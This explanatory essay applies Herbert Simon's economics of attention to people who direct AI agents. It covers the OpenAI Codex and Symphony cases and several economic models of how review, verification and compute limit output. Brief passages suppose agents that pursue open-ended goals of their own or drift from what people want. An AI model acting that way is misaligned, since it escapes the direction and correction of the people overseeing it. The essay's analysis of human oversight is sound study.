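# Herbert Simon's Economics of Attention Applied to Directing AI Systems

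## Simon's argument about attention and why it is applied to AI

The economics of attention treats human attention as a scarce resource that people have to divide among competing uses. Its best-known argument comes from the American scholar Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. The argument is now also applied to artificial intelligence, because AI systems write software, reports and analyses faster than anyone can read them, while people still choose what the systems work on and decide whether the results are good.

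An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little or no human input between steps. Given a bug report, for example, it may search the code, write a fix, run tests and submit the change. Compute is the computing power that runs such systems, and it can be measured in agent-hours (one agent working for one hour) or in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model takes in and produces. Here, a director is a person who sets goals for AI systems, answers their questions, watches them work and accepts or rejects what they deliver.

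Simon (1916–2001) trained as a political scientist and spent much of his career studying how organizations make decisions. His best-known idea, bounded rationality, is that people decide with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, so they settle for options that are good enough. He also helped found AI. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. His Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), opens with Alfred Marshall's view that economics is a psychological science that studies people as well as wealth, a description that fits an economics of attention.

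### The 1971 talk

Simon made his argument about attention in a talk called "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". In passages that the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, he describes neighbors who buy their daughter two rabbits for Easter, one male and one female. Before long the neighborhood is rich in rabbits, which Simon measures relative to the lettuce available. A world with many rabbits relative to its lettuce is short of lettuce. Every surplus therefore implies a shortage of something else, and somebody has to decide who gets what is scarce.

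Simon then put information in the place of the rabbits. He said it was "rather obvious" that information consumes the attention of its recipients. It follows, in his widely quoted line, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so attention has to be allocated with care. People have no less attention than before, but they have less for each item. The analogy understates the problem, because rabbits starve when the lettuce runs out, while documents keep accumulating even when nobody reads them.

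Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and that it cannot be calculated from the cost of producing and sending the information. He used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Half an hour a day comes to about 180 hours a year, which at almost any wage is worth far more than the subscription. Simon reported that his friends were alarmed, but not enough to cancel. He accepted that the paper might still be worth it, but objected that people ignored their reading time, which was the larger part of the cost.

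Organizations make the same mistake on a bigger scale. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's story of a Foreign Office that believed it had a communications crisis. Whenever world events were busy, the teletype machines that printed incoming dispatches fell behind, so the ministry replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the Foreign Minister and the others who had to process the dispatches would be able and willing to handle the larger volume. If they were not, the new printers could only move the backlog from the machine room to the minister's desk. Nobody had noticed that the slow teletypes limited how much the minister had to read.

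Simon attributed such errors to habits formed when information was scarce. Generations grew up admiring Abraham Lincoln for walking miles to borrow a book and reading it by firelight. These habits made sense with clay tablets and did little harm with the printing press, but Simon thought them quite unsuited to broadcasting and the photocopier. They lead people to design by the principle of "the more information the better."

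The short essay *Information and Attention* (2025) quotes the question Simon wanted designers to ask, which is how organizations can conserve their scarce attention and allocate it well. He told designers to start from how much a new system would allow other people not to see, since a system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. Designers usually start from the information the system will supply, which Simon called "doing things backwards." By Simon's reasoning, a good management information system reduces the time a manager spends receiving information.

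Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, thought Simon was too ready to discard stored knowledge. The economist Martin Shubik, another panelist, observed that full accounts do not protect the average stockholder, because one can swindle the unwary by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Simon had a similar worry about people who talk faster than their listeners can think, so that the listeners find the hole in the argument only the next day. His father had taught him to guard against this by never signing in the presence of a salesman.

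### Attention as a resource

Economists need to define attention before they can count it as an input to production. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2025) survey what psychologists and economists have learned about it. In the working-paper version, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) define attention as "the selective allocation of a scarce, rivalrous mental resource" among tasks that involve processing information, so the resource given to one task is unavailable to the others. They also use the word for the resource itself, which is the more convenient sense for discussing how much attention a director has.

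Attention is rivalrous because a minute that a director spends on one agent's plan is unavailable to every other agent, whereas a thousand people can read the same file without using it up. The definition also requires that a person could, in principle, control where the resource goes. Much of the time people don't control their attention, as when a sudden noise draws it automatically or boredom makes it drift. Still, attention is scarce and has competing uses, which is why Loewenstein and Wojtowicz want economists to list it alongside land, labor and capital.

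In 1957 Fairbanks, Guttman and Miron played listeners two spoken passages at once, one in each ear, and they could follow only one. The listeners had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. They seem to have been limited more by the number of separate streams than by the total rate of information. Experiments on hearing can't settle whether the same is true of supervising AI agents, but if it is, one agent that delivers twice as much would be easier to direct than two agents working on unrelated tasks.

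The other experiment comes from Daniel Kahneman, who worked on attention before turning to behavioral economics. Kahneman gave people a primary and a secondary task to do at once, and paid them for either only if they did the primary one perfectly. They gave the primary task all the attention it needed and, second by second, used whatever capacity was left on the other. They seemed to be dividing a limited supply of attention according to the rewards offered. Psychologists have since found a series of limits at different stages of perception and thought, so treating attention as a single supply measured in minutes is a simplification, though Loewenstein and Wojtowicz think it is a productive one for many economic questions.

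### Agents that write faster than people read

Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, which sells agents, writes in *Harness engineering* that human time and attention were the "one truly scarce resource" for a team there that built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed the company's coding agent, Codex. After five months they had about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (packages of proposed changes to a program), an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

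A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, or some 2,300 lines per engineer per day. At five lines a minute, reading them would take each engineer nearly eight hours, leaving no time for other work. The real volume was probably larger, because the final size of a program leaves out lines that the agents wrote and later replaced. Lopopolo reports that as output rose, the team's capacity to check quality became the bottleneck. Like the line printer, Codex produced text faster than people could read it. This is one team's account of its own employer's product, on a new program with no existing code to work around, but the mismatch in speed doesn't depend on those details.

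Setting goals takes up a director's attention, as does reading finished work. Before anything runs, someone has to decide what is worth doing, describe it, and state what would count as success. The OpenAI engineers ranked the work and turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, the conditions a result must meet. They found early progress slow and blamed this on how little they had specified rather than on Codex's abilities.

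An agent may face a choice that its instructions do not settle and ask a person to decide, which engineers call escalation. Answering takes attention, and the agent may sit idle until the answer comes. Monitoring means watching the work as it happens to step in if it goes wrong. The OpenAI team seems to have done little monitoring, since single runs of Codex regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep. Review comes at the end, when the director examines a result and accepts it or sends it back.

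The attention cost of a unit of AI work is the total number of minutes it requires for goals, questions, monitoring and review. As in Simon's calculation for the newspaper, the total cost of an agent's report is the cost of the compute that produced it plus the attention cost. A company that looks only at its compute bill makes the same mistake as Simon's friends.

### Systems that take their goals from outside

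Better agents might ask fewer questions and make fewer errors, but K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons to think that they might still need people to tell them what to do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks, and he opposed picturing advanced AI as a single mind with purposes of its own. He called these systems services. In an earlier talk, Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described a service as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources."

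The reasoning starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually cite this as a warning that a brilliant system could have terrible goals, but Drexler inferred from it that even a superhuman system can have a small goal, limited in scope and duration. For example, a translation program's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and this would stay true however much history and chemistry it learned in order to translate better.

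Making AI more capable does not settle what it should be used for. Someone still has to say which text needs translating, into what language and for whom. Drexler's list of tasks for AI services includes interpreting requests, asking for clarification and assessing users' feedback, all of which depend on a person who wants something. He saw human oversight of design work as valuable rather than as an impediment, because its role is to get people what they want.

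Drexler expected this to take only modest attention. He distinguished participation, in which people act inside a process and may delay it, from guidance, in which they set objectives and assess results, and from monitoring. Answering an agent's question is participation in this sense. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the process without delaying it. Drexler thought that basic AI research could run safely with relatively little guidance, but that applications in the world would need a good deal. He also expected systems to learn to predict what people approve of, and to consult a person mainly when they predicted concern and were unsure of approval, which would "focus scarce human attention" where it was needed.

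Loewenstein and Wojtowicz note that machine learning can either complement human attention or substitute for it, and that the balance may differ by industry. If predictions of a director's wishes became accurate, they would substitute for much goal-setting and most questions. They could hardly replace the director altogether, because whether they are right depends on what the director wants, and the director may change their mind.

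This argument depends on people giving AI systems their goals. Drexler accepted that people could also build agents with open-ended goals, and an agent that pursued its own purposes would not wait for a director to supply them. People might then have urgent reasons to watch it, but Simon's picture of a busy recipient would describe the situation poorly. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler still holds that structured workflows can steer even superintelligent capabilities without agents that follow their own agendas. The OpenAI project fits his description of a service well enough, since an engineer writes a prompt and Codex carries out that task.

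### Where the analogy is looser than it looks

Simon was talking about messages, which are useful only for what a reader learns from them, so a dispatch that nobody in the ministry reads is useless to the ministry. AI agents often deliver work that can be useful even if nobody checks it. A repaired program runs whether or not anyone has looked at the repair, and a translated manual can help customers even if the person who ordered it never opens it. Simon's story of the teletypes has no real counterpart to this unchecked output, meaning AI work that people use without anyone having examined it.

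The OpenAI team used a lot of code that no person had reviewed. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", Lopopolo writes, and other agents do almost all the reviewing. The team merges changes with few required checks because, at its volume of output, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a setting with low output. Work like this can be useful even if the director never reads it. Reading it protects against mistakes, and how much protection is worthwhile depends on how often the agents err and how serious the errors are. Skipping review is much safer for a test product with a few hundred users inside the company than for a hospital's dosing software.

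Skipping human review can also just postpone the work. Codex copied patterns in the existing code, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, clearing away what they called "AI slop." They then wrote their standards down as mechanical rules and had agents find violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the case published on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, concludes that a good harness (the rules and tools around an agent) should direct human input to where it is most important, without necessarily trying to eliminate it.

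The word "bottleneck" can mislead when applied to attention. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz point out that everything in a bottle eventually gets through the neck, whereas attention is selective and most of what it passes over is lost. When a director has no time to review an agent's work, that work may wait in a queue, be discarded, or be used unread. Which of these happens depends largely on policy, and the consequences are very different.

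Directors also choose how much work they receive from their agents. The Foreign Minister could not control how much happened in the world, but a director overwhelmed by twenty agents today can start ten tomorrow. However, directors must give some of their attention before the work begins, when they write the instructions. A subscriber who skips the newspaper saves half an hour and misses the news, whereas a director who saves perhaps ten minutes by hurrying the instructions may return to six hours of competent work on the wrong problem.

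## When human attention limits output and when compute does

Whether ten minutes of a director's time is worth more than six hours of an agent's depends on which is in short supply. An input is binding when its shortage currently limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little or nothing. A director can find the binding input by adding one unit of each in turn, leaving the rest unchanged, and seeing how much the value of output rises. Economists call that rise the input's shadow price, which can be far from its market price. For example, a company may pay a lot for computing power with a shadow price of zero because it already has more than it can use.

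### The test with fixed proportions

In the simplest case, every agent-hour requires a set number of minutes of attention, extra compute can't make up for a missing minute, and work is worthless until the director has checked it. Checked output is then the smaller of two quantities:

checked agent-hours = min(agent-hours of compute, minutes of attention ÷ attention cost)

Suppose a director has 300 minutes of attention a day, each agent-hour requires 10 minutes of it, and there is enough compute for 200 agent-hours. Output is then limited to 30 agent-hours, and the compute for the other 170 goes unused. Doubling the compute would only raise the unused amount to 370 agent-hours.

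If a checked agent-hour is worth $60 and costs $5 to run, it nets $55. Another hour of attention would allow six more, so the shadow price of attention is $330 an hour. The shadow price of compute is zero because only attention is limiting output.

Compute limits output instead if each agent-hour needs little enough attention. At 1.5 minutes per agent-hour, the director's 300 minutes cover exactly the 200 agent-hours available, and below that compute runs out first. If each agent-hour needed one minute, another hour of the director's time would be worth nothing and another agent-hour of compute would be worth $55. Tools that save attention are therefore very valuable only until compute becomes the limit. Halving the attention needed from 10 minutes to 5 doubles output, but halving it from 1.5 minutes to 45 seconds adds nothing until the company buys more compute.

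### When unchecked work is worth something

The assumption that unchecked work is worthless clearly doesn't fit the OpenAI team's unreviewed code. Suppose instead that an unchecked agent-hour is worth $20 on average. It costs $5 to run, so the director should run all 200, check 30 and use the other 170 unchecked. The day's net value rises from $1,650 to $4,200.

Checking now raises the value of an agent-hour from $20 to $60. A person can do six checks in an hour, so an hour of attention is worth $240. Compute also has a positive shadow price, because another unchecked agent-hour brings in $15. Attention now limits the quality of the work rather than its volume.

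The $20 is an average, and some agent-hours could do a lot of damage. For example, four in five might each produce $60 of sound work, while the fifth does $140 of harm unless the director catches and fixes the error. If the harm were $240, unchecked work would be worth nothing on average, and the director should go back to running only 30 agent-hours.

Unchecked work still needs instructions. If setting the goal takes 2 of the 10 minutes, then 300 minutes can start at most 150 agent-hours, and attention limits volume again. On these numbers, the director should write instructions all day and review nothing, because ten minutes can cover either one checked agent-hour, which brings in $55, or five unchecked ones, which together bring in $75. Checking becomes the better use of time if an unchecked agent-hour is worth less than $16, so it would be reckless to stop reviewing without a good estimate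 of that value.

| Case | Agent-hours run | Agent-hours checked | Net value per day | Value of one more hour of attention | Value of one more agent-hour of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked work is worthless; attention cost is 10 minutes | 30 | 30 | $1,650 | $330 | $0 |
| Unchecked work is worthless; attention cost is 1 minute | 200 | 200 | $11,000 | $0 | $55 |
| Unchecked work is worth $20 and needs no attention | 200 | 30 | $4,200 | $240 | $15 |
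| Unchecked work is worth $20 and needs 2 minutes | 150 | 0 | $2,250 | $450 | $0 |

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, expresses the limit on checking as a share of the work:

share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)}

Here G is the number of outputs that need checking, κ is the human effort that each requires, V is the human effort available, and m is the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, as automated tests do. With no mechanical checking, the director above can check 300/(10 × 200), or 15 percent, of the outputs. In Gan's own illustration, machines do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent of the work is checked. If the work doubles, the checked share falls to 40 percent. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 100 percent however much the agents produce.

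### Substitution and hiring

The switch between inputs is less sharp than fixed proportions suggest, because directors can choose how much attention to give each piece of work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models each increase in the depth of a check as taking more effort than the last. The first minutes catch errors that are easy to spot, while deeper checks might involve recomputing a result independently or consulting an expert. Suppose a two-minute skim adds $20, half of the $40 that a full ten-minute check adds. In the case where unchecked work needs no attention, 150 skims in 300 minutes would add $3,000 to the value of the day's work, compared with $1,200 for 30 full checks in the same time.

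Something like this may have happened in scientific peer review. Gan reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021, but that review length has fallen from its 2022 peak and reviewers have become less confident. Someone who counted only the reviews would conclude that checking had kept pace. The figures don't establish that AI caused the decline, or that the shorter reviews were worse.

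AI can also substitute for effort directly. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person with total capacity C spends effort t on each project, so the expected number of successes is

(1 − e^(−αs−t)) × C/(t + t0)

The first factor is the chance that a project succeeds, which rises with the person's effort t and with αs, the contribution of an AI system of scale s. The second factor is the number of projects, which depends on t and on t0, a fixed amount of effort that each project requires. With t0 set to 1 for illustration, raising αs from 0 to 0.5 cuts the best value of t from about 1.15 to 0.36. The person takes on 58 percent more projects, the success rate falls from 68 to 58 percent, and total successes rise by a third. More AI raises output here even though human capacity hasn't grown, which would be ruled out if human effort and AI had to be used in fixed proportions.

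To get the benefit, the person has to know how much the AI contributes. If it contributed 0.25 and the person believed it contributed 0.5, they would put too little effort into each project and lose more than half of the possible gain.

Better agents require less human attention, but Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that under fairly ordinary assumptions human effort remains proportional to the size of the task. Liang divides a task into E decisions. For some fraction of them, ν, the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Checking, correcting and breaking the task into pieces also each take a constant amount of effort per decision. Total human effort is the sum of these four rates multiplied by E, so a task twice as large takes twice the effort. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which implies that a program that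 must run a tenth of its work in sequence can never run more than ten times faster, however many processors it has.

Liang's simulations suggest how much less attention directing agents might require. At a novelty rate of 30 percent, a more capable agent that corrects most of its own errors reduced effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. The same proportional cut would lower the attention required of the director from 10 minutes to about 4.3 and raise checked output from 30 agent-hours to 70, though attention would still limit output. In another simulation, the agent went from guessing none of what the person wanted to guessing 99 percent of it, and effort fell from 1.05 units to 0.06. That would reduce the attention required to about 34 seconds, and compute would limit output instead. The simulations rest on Liang's own assumptions and invented effort values, so they don't show how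 real agents will improve.

The assumptions could fail in several ways. If machines can check the result, as they can with a formal proof, human checking may stop growing with the size of the task. One high-level instruction can settle many small decisions. An agent that learned a person's preferences during a task might need fewer instructions as it went along, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to be wrong. Until one of these happens on a large scale, a fixed number of minutes of human attention per agent-hour seems a reasonable first approximation.

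A company can also hire more directors. At a shadow price of $330 an hour, a second director who costs $100 an hour is well worth hiring. Seven directors at 300 minutes each would cover all 200 agent-hours, and an eighth would add nothing because compute would then be the limit. A shortage of attention therefore often lasts only for the weeks or months it takes to hire and train someone.

But directors have to coordinate with each other. If each spends 10 minutes a day with every other, each of ten directors loses 90 minutes, and together they do the work of seven. Liang argues that the best team size shrinks as agents improve, because each person's larger output creates more to coordinate. Suitable directors may also be hard to find. Gan suggests that much of the skill of judging work comes from having done it, so a company that automates junior work could later run short of people able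 to review work. Any such shortage would appear only after the missing juniors would have become senior. Gan says this prediction is untested, and a near-term test on the employment of young workers found no effect.

### A falling cost to automate and a stubborn cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They argue that the human capacity to verify what agents do, rather than intelligence, now limits growth. Their model ranks tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). Automating a task costs i/K, where K stands for compute and the knowledge it can draw on. As K grows, the cost of automating every task falls toward zero, and firms use agents wherever the cost is below the human wage w.

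The cost to verify a task is w × t/S. Here t is the time until the outcome shows whether the result was right, which may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. S is the verifier's stock of experience, which lets an expert judge a result before then. More compute makes automation cheaper but doesn't change the cost of verification, because compute doesn't appear in this formula. Firms can afford to verify a task if the cost is below a budget B.

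The two thresholds sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify make up the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the "runaway risk zone". People keep doing the tasks that aren't cheap to automate, which fall into two zones depending on whether they are affordable to verify.

Suppose people can verify 30 percent of tasks, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. When agents can cheaply do 40 percent of all tasks, 12 percent of tasks are in the safe zone and 28 percent are in the risk zone. If compute doubles and agents can do 80 percent, the zones grow to 24 and 56 percent, so verified and unverified work both double. Once agents can do every task, the safe zone stops growing at 30 percent.

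Firms also use agents outside the safe zone. They choose a verification budget by weighing its cost against the damage they would have to pay for, and Catalini and colleagues show that the budget collapses as this liability approaches zero. The same happens in the worked example if customers, not the firm, bear the $140 of harm from every fifth unchecked agent-hour. An unchecked agent-hour is then worth $48 to the firm on average, so an hour of checking is worth only $72 to it. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the firm will stop checking, even though an hour of checking is worth $240 when customers' losses are included.

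This is the most convincing part of the model because it assumes only an ordinary conflict between private and social costs. The larger claim, that verification limits growth, requires stronger assumptions, including that unverified agent work consumes resources without adding productive capacity. That assumption is more pessimistic than the worked example, where unchecked work was worth $20, and it is hard to reconcile with the working product that OpenAI's team built from largely unreviewed code. If much unverified work is useful, the economy could grow much faster than verification does.

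Another difficulty is that the cost to verify isn't really a cost of attention. An investor may spend an afternoon reviewing a deal and then wait eight years to learn whether it was a good one. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait, since the person who approved the deal is responsible for it throughout, and they say outright that a firm pays an expert for more than "inspection minutes". The wait may well be a real cost, but it is a cost of carrying risk. The investor can attend to other things in the meantime, and insurance could relieve the shortage without freeing up anyone's time.

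"Binding" also overstates how much human attention limits output in their production function. The function combines verified agents and human steering in a Cobb-Douglas form, in which more of either input always raises output. If the two have equal weight and people do little of the measurable work themselves, doubling the number of verified agents raises effective labor by about 41 percent. Limited human attention therefore slows growth but doesn't stop it. Further deployment can still be harmful if unverified agents have drifted far enough from what people want, because those agents consume resources.

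Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the verification budget and the path of compute as given. They haven't estimated the model from data, so their curves are illustrations. They expect expert verifiers' wages to rise as verifiers become scarcer, which would make verification even more expensive, but the core model doesn't include this effect. They also treat AI that checks AI as a source of false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots. This relies on an assumption about how closely the systems' errors match.

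### When more tokens reduce output

In the worked example, surplus compute is harmless. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, describes a software company in which it does damage. The company divides a fixed budget between engineers and tokens, and its output is

Q = A × N^(α+β) × T^β × e^(−λT)

N is the number of engineers, and T is the number of tokens per engineer per month. A stands for conditions such as clean code and good automated tests. T^β represents the help engineers get from AI, with diminishing returns, and e^(−λT) represents the attention they lose to auditing and debugging its output.

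Each additional token changes output at a proportional rate of β/T − λ, so output rises until T = β/λ and falls after that. With β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens, output peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer per month. Beyond the peak, engineers spend so much time on review that the company ships less, even if the tokens are free.

Output is rather flat near its peak. With these parameters, an engineer who uses 25 million tokens produces 93 percent of the maximum, one who uses 100 million produces 88 percent, and one who uses 200 million produces about 52 percent. A company that was wrong about the best level by a factor of two would lose around a tenth of its output, which might be hard to notice among the other things that affect a software team.

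Output falls beyond the peak only if engineers have to deal with everything the agents produce. If they could leave the surplus unread or stop the agents, output would level off. Whether surplus compute is wasteful or harmful therefore depends on who decides how much the agents run. An engineer who starts agents when there is time to review their work shouldn't end up far beyond the peak, but one whose employer sets targets for token use might.

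Montes de Oca acknowledges that the 50 million figure comes from assumed parameters and checks their plausibility in an appendix. For β, Montes de Oca uses experiments in which AI raised output by 15 to 40 percent and treats each gain as the effect of doubling AI input, which gives values from 0.20 to 0.49. This is a loose reading, since most of those experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't. For λ, Montes de Oca starts from reports that heavy users consume around 70 million tokens a month, assumes that the productive ceiling is between 50 and 100 million, and picks λ to match. The peak is therefore partly an input to the calculation. Across the ranges in the appendix, it could be anywhere from 25 million to about 120 million tokens.

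The token price is also stylized. The main illustration uses $300 per million tokens, while typical spending is $150 to $250 per developer per month, or 1 to 2 percent of what a developer costs. Montes de Oca concludes that at typical spending, the best allocation is very close to the peak. A company at that level should use tokens until another one adds almost nothing, at which point engineers' attention limits output.

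Below the peak, engineers and tokens are complements, because another engineer makes tokens more useful. But they also compete for the same budget, and the best split depends heavily on how token use varies between engineers. If it varies unpredictably by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the company plans to use, greater variation favors fewer engineers with more tokens each. If the variation grows in proportion to planned use, the effect reverses. Montes de Oca leaves open which assumption is true, a question to be settled with usage data.

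The engineers in this model are identical and work separately. With α = 0.6, doubling their number at the same T doubles output, so the model leaves out the coordination costs that Liang emphasizes. It also leaves out shared review queues and specialist reviewers, either of which could probably move the peak.

### Attention selects, and it isn't all alike

All of these calculations treat attention as a quantity that work uses up at a steady rate. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz give two reasons to doubt this. First, they object to the bottleneck metaphor, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to describe the limit on how much of what we sense reaches higher thought. The metaphor implies that the contents are uniform, leave in no particular order, and all get out eventually, whereas attention selects what gets through.

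Which work a director checks can matter more than how many minutes the director spends checking. Gan's formula gives the share of work that people check but, by design, does not cover which work they choose. In the earlier case, the director can check 30 of 200 agent-hours, and checking an agent-hour adds $40 on average. If a check adds $250 for 25 of those agent-hours and $10 for the other 175, a director who checks 30 at random can expect to add $1,200. One who finds the 25 risky ones and checks them plus five others adds $6,300.

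Selection also lowers the shadow price of attention, the value of one more hour. Once the director has dealt with the risky work, the next hour goes to six agent-hours where checking adds $10 each, so it is worth $60 instead of $240. A lot of unread output is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of attention. This director leaves 170 agent-hours unread, but would lose money by hiring a reviewer at $100 an hour to read them.

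Finding the risky work is the difficult part. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a firm that has to divide a limited number of human judgments among many AI-assisted tasks. If the firm knew how difficult each task was, it could use a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 to assign judgments in proportion to the square root of importance times difficulty divided by cost. A task four times as difficult as another would get twice as many. In practice, firms rarely know beforehand where the AI is reliable, so they have to use some of their checks to find out. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz make a similar point about individuals, who use up attention deciding where to direct it.

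Their other objection is that attention isn't one resource. Vision, working memory (which holds the few items a person is thinking about) and the control that keeps a person on task have separate limits, and expertise changes how heavily a task draws on them. A chess grandmaster can win dozens of games at once because long practice has made much of the work automatic, a finding that goes back partly to Herbert Simon's experiments. Similarly, an experienced director may recognize a bad plan at a glance where a novice needs ten minutes, so how much attention a task needs depends on both the person and the kind of work.

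Minutes from different people aren't interchangeable either. Suppose 2 of the 10 minutes each agent-hour needs must come from the one engineer who understands the payment system, and this engineer has 30 minutes free each day. Output is then 15 agent-hours, half of what the team's 300 minutes would otherwise allow. The other reviewers have time to spare, so another hour from them wouldn't increase output. Someone who looked only at the team's total minutes would correctly conclude that attention limits output, but wouldn't know to hire a second person who understands the payment system.

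Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still think it makes sense to treat attention as a single constraint when only one kind of attention matters for the problem, or when several kinds work together so closely toward the same goal that they behave as one system. Working memory and mental control often do this when someone thinks through a problem. Carefully reviewing a single agent's plan probably qualifies, but monitoring five agents while writing instructions for a sixth probably doesn't, because the tasks interfere with each other and the minutes spent on each can't be added into one total for attention.

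Time of day also matters, because people mostly can't store attention. A director who is free all morning can't save that time for agents that finish at midnight, so work may wait even when the director has enough total minutes in the day. People can also concentrate harder for short periods, which slightly increases the attention available.

The binding-input test still works despite these objections if it is applied to one more hour from a specific person, at a time when the work is available, spent on whatever that person would look at next. It can't use a single price for all attention. In the worked example, $240 an hour was correct only for a director who picks what to check at random.

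## Which input has been scarcer in 2025 and 2026

Two episodes in 2026 came fairly close to testing which input is scarcer. The evidence is less tidy than the worked examples, because real companies don't add exactly one hour of attention or one agent-hour of compute and measure what happens. OpenAI sharply reduced the attention its engineers spent on each coding task, and the amount of merged code rose a lot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found thousands of software flaws without a matching increase in the people who deal with them, and the number of fixed flaws rose very little.

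### OpenAI's Symphony

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI soon ran into another limit. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that each engineer would open a few Codex sessions, assign tasks, review the output, correct the agents and start again. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions. With more, they forgot which session was doing what, jumped between windows to push agents back on track, and had to debug long tasks that had stalled, and their productivity fell. In *Building Symphony*, the engineer behind the eventual solution writes that even the smartest colleagues lost track after working on half a dozen tasks for hours.

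That ceiling is itself evidence of which input is scarcer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its employees use, so an engineer could open a sixth session at any time. But a sixth session made things worse, and more compute therefore had negative value for that engineer, much as it does beyond the peak in Montes de Oca's model.

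The team's answer was Symphony, which OpenAI released in April 2026 as a written specification that anyone can implement. Symphony connects Codex to Linear, a program where software teams track tasks as tickets on a board. For each open ticket, it sets up a separate workspace and keeps an agent running there until the task is done. If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it. People write the tickets and review the results, but nobody has to watch the agent while it works.

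Large jobs start with a planning ticket. An agent studies the code and proposes a plan, and once a person is satisfied with it, the agent breaks it into a tree of smaller tickets. Symphony starts a ticket only when the ones it depends on are finished. In one case, agents waited to upgrade React, a library for building interfaces, until the project had moved to a new build tool. Agents also file tickets when they notice a problem outside their current task, and engineers decide later whether to pursue it. Product managers and designers can request a feature without opening the code, and they get back a package that includes a video of the feature working.

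Symphony also handles the last step, which is slow and fragile in a code base as large as OpenAI's. It watches the automated tests, resolves conflicts with other people's changes and retries failed checks, so engineers don't have to monitor this step.

On some teams, merged pull requests rose sixfold in the first three weeks. Lopopolo's team had earlier averaged 3.5 per engineer per day, or about 86 minutes each if an engineer has 300 minutes of attention a day. At six times that rate, each would get about 14 minutes. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't report hours, so this only illustrates how far the attention spent on each pull request would have to fall if engineers worked no longer than before.

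Symphony reduced the attention each task needs, and output rose, as expected if attention was the binding input. If compute had been the binding input, output should not have risen, because Symphony doesn't reduce the compute Codex needs. It probably uses more tokens, since agents run around the clock. The engineers could already use more compute, but found that it didn't help until they stopped supervising every session.

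The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Merged pull requests don't measure value, and the extra ones may have been smaller or less important than the teams' earlier ones. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that engineers began to file experimental tickets because trying an idea now took so little effort. They discard some of that work, and some of what they merge may not have been needed. Three weeks is also about long enough to clear a backlog of easy bugs.

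The sixfold figure should not be read as the return on attention. There was no control group, and Symphony changed several things at once: more people could request work, agents ran through the night, and the team improved its tests and documentation. Engineers may also have reviewed each change less carefully, in which case part of the rise came from accepting more unchecked output. The figure comes from the company that sells Codex and covers only "some teams"; the gain was presumably smaller on the others.

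Once engineers assigned work by ticket, they also lost the ability to correct an agent midway, and sometimes the result missed the point completely. They generally responded by adding tests, giving agents a way to operate the product through a browser, and writing clearer documentation so that the next attempt would go better, rather than repairing the result by hand. *Building Symphony* describes a ticket status called "Rework" for the worst cases, in which the engineer rewrites the description and the agent starts again from scratch, with instructions to avoid its old approach. Restarting saves perhaps a few minutes of steering but discards all the compute used on the failed attempt, so it makes sense only where attention is worth far more than compute.

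Engineers kept using interactive sessions for ambiguous tasks and those that needed judgment and expertise. Symphony handled most of the routine work, so engineers could now focus on one hard problem at a time. Their attention probably still limited progress on those problems almost as much as before.

A stress test showed that saving attention isn't enough. Symphony's builder set it to work on a simple to-do app that had none of the usual preparation for agents, and told one agent to file feature requests in an endless loop. The system used millions of tokens per second without difficulty, but the result was "total chaos," as agents broke each other's work, got stuck resolving conflicts and struggled to get a working copy of the app running.

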